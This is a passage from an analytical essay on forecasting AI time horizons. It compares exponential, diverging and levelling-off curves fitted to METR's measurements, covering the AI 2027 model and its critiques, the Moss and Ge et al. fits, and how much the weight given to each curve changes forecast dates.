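| 4 | 0.5 | 1,386 hours | infinite |

The relative horizon becomes infinite in year 3 because the gap between the system and the experts closes. Just before then, the gap is nearly proportional to the time left, so the relative horizon follows a hyperbola with B equal to 1. In year 3 the system's error rate falls at the same pace as before, and the system still fails half of all tasks that take 693 hours. Here the infinity is a correct reading of the measure, although every physical quantity involved is finite and changes smoothly.

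The fixed-level horizon can become infinite in a very different way. Suppose the success rate levels off at p on long tasks, and the rest of the curve falls exponentially:

success rate = p + (1 − p)·e^(−L/100)

with L in hours. The 50% time horizon is 179 hours when p is 40%, 393 hours when p is 49% and 622 hours when p is 49.9%. At 50% it is infinite. The horizon rises only modestly until p is almost exactly 50%, so its earlier values would give little warning. A forecaster can therefore accept that the horizon will one day be infinite and still have no reason to choose a curve whose doublings each take 10% less time.

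### Tests of an infinite time horizon

Evaluators could learn more by separating the length of a task from its difficulty. In METR's tests, one task that takes a few seconds is to identify which of four files is a shell script, a type of small program. One eight-hour task is to speed up a financial program by writing specialised code for graphics chips. A system might fail the longer task because it lacks the skill or because it makes a careless error. Greater skill could remove failures of skill at every length, but the chance of a careless error could still grow as tasks get longer.

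One test would be to give a system increasing amounts of the same kind of work, such as translating 10, 100 and then 1,000 pages of similar text. The success rate would fall towards zero if the rate of fatal errors per page stayed constant, but it might level off if that rate fell quickly enough.

If the error rate is constant, the ratio of the 50% to the 80% time horizon stays at ln 2/ln 1.25, or about 3.1, however good the system becomes. A ratio that rises well above 3.1 would be evidence against a constant error rate. It would not prove that the success rate levels off, because a success rate that falls slowly, such as L^(−0.05), also gives a very high ratio.

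No set of tests can fully settle whether a time horizon is infinite, because every set has a longest task. If that task takes 1,000 hours, a horizon of a million hours and an infinite one could produce almost the same results. A forecaster can avoid the problem by predicting when the 50% time horizon will pass 80,000 hours, the length of a working life. Both horizons are above that threshold, so the forecast does not depend on which is correct.

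## Whether data can settle the weight on the diverging curve

New observations can change the weight on a curve only if the candidate curves predict them differently. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. For curves S and E,

new odds of S = old odds of S × P(observation if S is right)/P(observation if E is right)

In year 2 of the running example, the two curves are so close that the fraction is near 1 and a measurement barely changes the odds. By year 7, a single measurement is enough to tell the curves apart. The forecaster needs good measurements from the years in between, early enough to act on them.

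Forecasts of AI time horizons show how difficult it is in practice to settle the weight with data. In 2025 and 2026, several groups fitted curves to METR's measurements and made very different forecasts.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project published the AI 2027 timelines model in April 2025. The model forecasts when a leading AI company will develop a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and extends the trend to a threshold chosen by each forecaster. Eli Lifland chose 10 years of human work, and the other main forecaster chose 1.5 months.

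titotal's figure for the weight on the model's diverging curve was roughly 40%. The group's own reply to him, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, gives 45%, with another 10% for growth slower than exponential. The forecasters ran many simulations and reported the median and range of the resulting dates.

Regardless of these weights, the model also assumes that AI systems speed up AI research. It applies this speedup to every curve, so even the "exponential" version grows faster than exponentially, as titotal points out. The 45% weight is on the separate claim that each doubling of the time horizon takes less research progress than the last.

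### The starting horizon and the doubling time

titotal objected that the divergence date does not depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user had tested this by changing the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

The forecasters reply that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. They think the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the systems already are, so a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling time.

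Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If the doubling time is 4.5 months at 15 minutes and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling time at 15 nanoseconds is about 16 years. The curve then diverges after about 163 years, instead of 45 months.

This answers the objection to the shape of the curve but doesn't show that the curve is right. The forecasters still had to choose the 10%, and they gave it no range of uncertainty in the original model. titotal's comparison of two fitted curves, one infinite by 2030 and the other at a few months that year, is harder to answer. The forecasters don't dispute it, and they agree that many different lines fit the data.

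### Why the forecasters chose a high weight

The forecasters say that their weight on the diverging curve rests mainly on conceptual arguments and that past data provide little evidence for it. They now think 45% was too low. One of their arguments is that sufficiently capable systems would have an infinite time horizon.

The forecasters also argue that later doublings should come more easily because the skills they require carry over from one long task to another. They argue that a system that can already handle one-minute tasks needs mostly specialised knowledge to handle two-minute tasks, whereas going from 1,000 years to 2,000 years depends more on planning, dividing up the work and correcting mistakes.

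titotal doubts this for current AI systems, which learn from huge numbers of examples. Short tasks have many more examples and tutorials than long ones, which could make the later doublings harder. Neither side has measured the difficulty of these doublings directly.

Lifland used his intuition to estimate the relative difficulty of several increases in task length, then calculated what those estimates implied for the doubling factor d, the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one. Comparing the step from 1 to 4 hours with the step from 1 to 4 weeks implied a d of about 0.93. Comparing the step from 1 to 4 weeks with the step from 1 to 4 years implied about 0.7. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 64 months if d is 0.93 throughout and after 15 months if it is 0.7. Lifland calls his estimates weak evidence but says little other evidence exists.

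In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the group's forecasters, leans against reading the faster growth since 2024 as evidence for a diverging curve. Progress also sped up on other benchmarks, where nobody expects superexponential growth. He thinks the more likely cause is that companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and they cannot keep expanding it at that pace.

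### Corrections that moved the forecast more than the curve did

After titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, found errors and weaknesses in the model, the forecasters corrected it. With Lifland's settings, the median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

The change came from several fixes, not from a lower weight on the diverging curve. About 9 of the 27 months came from fixing a bug that titotal found in the code that estimated how much AI speeds up AI research. When titotal ran the model backwards, he found that it made progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one forecaster's own estimate of AI's contribution was between 3% and 30%.

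At its median settings, the original model gives January 2027 on the diverging curve and September 2028 on the exponential, a difference of 20 months. The corrections therefore moved the forecast more than switching curves would have.

Running a model backwards can expose errors like this, but it is a poor way to choose the weight. After the fix, the diverging curve matched past time horizons better and the exponential worse. The forecasters say this was luck, because they had not checked the match before publishing the model.

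### Four trends through the same measurements

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) makes a more formal comparison using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the test-takers are AI systems and the questions are METR's tasks. Ability corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, so if ability rises linearly over time, the horizon grows exponentially.

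Moss fitted four trends and scored how well each predicted results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, and Moss considers the four fits equally good. The table gives the average dates at which the 50% time horizon reaches two thresholds, with 95% intervals for the later threshold.

| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
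| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never | |

The straight line and the quadratic differ by 10 months for the one-month threshold and by 31 months for the 125-year threshold. Moss warns that the intervals are also too narrow, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact.

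None of these four curves diverges, but Moss also tried one that does. That curve's estimated divergence date hardly moved from the prior, the range assumed before looking at the data, so a forecaster who started with a different range would have ended with a different date. The data did not determine the shape of the curve or, if the curve diverges, the date.

In the comments, a METR researcher objected that Moss had left out older systems, going back to GPT-2 in 2019. The researcher expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole series best. When Moss added the older systems, the scores differed by only about 3 points. The longer series provides more data, but it has a visible bend that no single smooth curve follows well, which makes every candidate less believable.

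The forecast date depends almost as much on the definition of success as on the curve. An 80% time horizon can describe a task of average difficulty for its length or a randomly chosen task of that length. On the straight-line trend, switching to the random-task definition moves the date when the horizon reaches 125 years from December 2032 to August 2034. METR's researchers dispute how far apart the two definitions are, and one of them obtained much higher 80% horizons for random tasks from a similar analysis.

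### A logistic curve fitted to the same record

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that the time horizon may be about to level off. They fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading systems and put its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, at 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a logistic curve in its original study, but put the inflection point far in the future.

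METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon, so errors of the same proportion count equally, whereas Ge and colleagues minimise the squared error in the time horizon itself. Suppose a curve gives 2 minutes for a system with a horizon of 1 minute, and 150 minutes for a system with a horizon of 160. The second squared error is 100 times the first, even though the first estimate is double the true value and the second is only about 6% too low. The logistic fit therefore depends mostly on the newest systems and very little on those from the early years.

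Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with METR's curve is unfair for this reason, and that they tested each curve on the data they used to fit it. They present levelling off as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as an established forecast. A later version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, has a more confident title but relies on the same kind of fit.

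Newer measurements count against that logistic curve. Its inflection is in June 2025, and a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection, so it could at most double after that. METR (2026) put the 50% time horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about three and a half hours when it introduced its current task suite. That implies a ceiling of roughly seven hours at most, but METR later estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Growth could still level off, but later and at a higher level than this fit implies.

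Ge and colleagues also propose a model that is harder to rule out. It multiplies two logistic curves, one for the underlying language model and one for training in step-by-step reasoning. They prove that a product of evenly spaced logistic curves can keep growing fast until the last component levels off. A long record of apparently exponential growth could therefore come from a series of technologies that each leveled off. Further growth would depend on the next breakthrough, which cannot be predicted from past horizons.

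In the fit by Ge and colleagues, the reasoning component passes its inflection in June 2026, and the forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. METR's plot stops just before the two forecasts separate. It ends in May 2026 with Claude Mythos, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's list of research notes, *Notes*, includes no reply to Ge and colleagues.

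### How much the curve matters in the newer model

The AI Futures Project replaced its original model in December 2025. The new version relates the time horizon to the computing power and research that go into AI systems, and its median doubling factor is 0.92. At median settings, it predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the original model's diverging curve did.

Most of the delay comes from other parts of the model. The forecasters attribute about two years of it to a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. They attribute about one year each to slower growth in computing power and staff, to the computing power that experiments need, and to changes in other settings, mainly those for the time horizon.

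Kokotajlo found that, with his settings, removing superexponential growth in the time horizon moves the date at which AI could replace a company's entire coding staff from 2029 to 2034. But the date is 2030 if the time horizon grows exponentially and doubles about every four months, as it has since companies expanded reinforcement learning. Disagreement about the current doubling time can therefore change the forecast nearly as much as disagreement about the curve.

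The forecasters adjust the model's output before publishing their final views. Lifland moved his median for the same milestone from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown errors and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo added a year to his. In February 2026 the METR researcher Thomas Kwa published a simpler, eight-parameter version, which predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

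### Data may run out before the curves separate

METR's current suite has about 230 tasks, none of which takes a human more than 30 hours. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry shows how uncertain the results become near that limit. His main example is Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% time horizon was the longest at the time.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
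| Treat all tasks under 15 minutes as successes | 9 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | about 8 hours, possibly 5 to 12 |

In the second row, a better record gives a shorter horizon, which looks wrong but follows from how METR fits a smooth curve to success rates at all task lengths. When the system fails a few very easy tasks, the curve becomes flatter and crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter length.

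The task lengths are uncertain too. When no human has been timed completing a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take. Barry finds that only 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. A commenter on Moss's analysis who works with METR said that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had human timings. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

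For example, two curves could start at AI 2027's 15 minutes, with a first doubling of 4.5 months. One keeps that doubling time, and on the other each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

| Months from start | Exponential | Diverging curve |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 18 | 4 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |

Suppose 95% of measurements are within a factor of two of the truth, and the forecaster starts with 45% weight on the diverging curve and 55% on the exponential. A reading of 7.2 hours in month 18 raises the diverging curve's weight to about 77%, while a reading of 4 hours lowers it to about 17%. A single reading in month 24 would be almost conclusive, but the diverging curve predicts 38 hours by then, which is longer than any task in METR's suite.

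Even the shift in month 18 depends on knowing the exponential's doubling time. An exponential that doubles every 3.7 months also gives 7.2 hours in month 18, and 3.7 months is within Moss's 95% interval. If the forecaster allows for that faster exponential, the reading is much weaker evidence of divergence. Testing more systems would help, but less than the same number of independent measurements would, because METR tests every system on the same tasks and any error in the task lengths affects all the results.

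Longer tasks would not necessarily solve the problem. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Their fits predicted held-out results better than the standard curve did. They found that tasks taking between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems, so the systems had to improve much less to go from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

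The same thing could happen with longer tasks. If tasks of 20 hours and 200 hours turn out to be almost equally hard, a steadily improving system would move quickly from one horizon to the other, and a forecaster could mistake the jump for the beginning of a divergence. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting task difficulty against human time to detect such flat stretches.

The choice of measure can also change the shape of the trend. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines an AI system's horizon as the longest task length at which it is more reliable than human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. In a discussion on the page *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the measure's author argues that this horizon probably grows hyperbolically and METR's probably grows exponentially. The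 weight on the diverging curve therefore has to be set for a particular measure.

Kokotajlo feared in December 2025 that METR would have basically given up measuring time horizons by 2027, because long tasks are so expensive to build and time. He would prefer regular studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, which would also measure something closer to what the forecast is about. METR warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, partly because the remaining failures may take people longer to fix.

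### Recalculating the forecast for different weights

When data cannot fix the weight, a forecaster can show how the result depends on it. If w is the weight on the diverging curve and the rest is on an exponential, then

P(crossing by a date) = w·P(crossing on the diverging curve) + (1 − w)·P(crossing on the exponential)

Going from the same starting horizon of 15 minutes to Lifland's threshold of 10 years of work, or 20,000 hours, takes 16.3 doublings. Together, these doublings last 16.3 times as long as the first one on the exponential and 8.2 times as long on the diverging curve. As in AI 2027, the first doubling time has a lognormal distribution with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. The calculation leaves out AI's effect on research, so it does not reproduce the published forecast.

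| Weight on the diverging curve | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 31% | 81% | 6.4 years |
| 1% | 7% | 31% | 81% | 6.4 years |
| 10% | 10% | 36% | 83% | 6.1 years |
| 20% | 14% | 41% | 85% | 5.7 years |
| 30% | 18% | 46% | 86% | 5.3 years |
| 45% | 23% | 53% | 89% | 4.8 years |

The weight matters most for the early dates. Raising it from zero to 45% almost quadruples the chance of crossing within three years but adds only 8 percentage points to the ten-year chance. Someone planning for the next decade can therefore largely ignore the dispute over the weight, but it affects decisions about what must be ready in three years.

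Forecasters should publish such a table because a single forecast hides their judgement about the weight. Readers who find the conceptual arguments weak can use the 10% row, and those who accept them can use the 45% row. Readers who have worked out the break-even weight for a precaution can compare it with the weight they give the curve. The table also helps readers follow revisions. When AI 2027's median moved by 27 months, readers needed to know whether the forecasters had changed their minds about the curve or corrected something else.

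Forecasters should also vary the other main assumptions. With a weight of 45%, the five-year chance is 53%. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last instead of 10%, the chance falls to 43%, as it would if the weight were cut to about 25%. If the median first doubling time is 7 months, close to METR's long-run trend, the chance falls to 30%, slightly lower than if the forecaster had dropped the diverging curve. The weight matters less with the other forecaster's threshold of 1.5 months of work, where raising it from zero to 45% increases the chance only from 68% to 78%.

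In the same table for the mean time horizon, every entry would be infinite, even with zero weight on the diverging curve, because the lognormal distribution allows the exponential to double arbitrarily fast.
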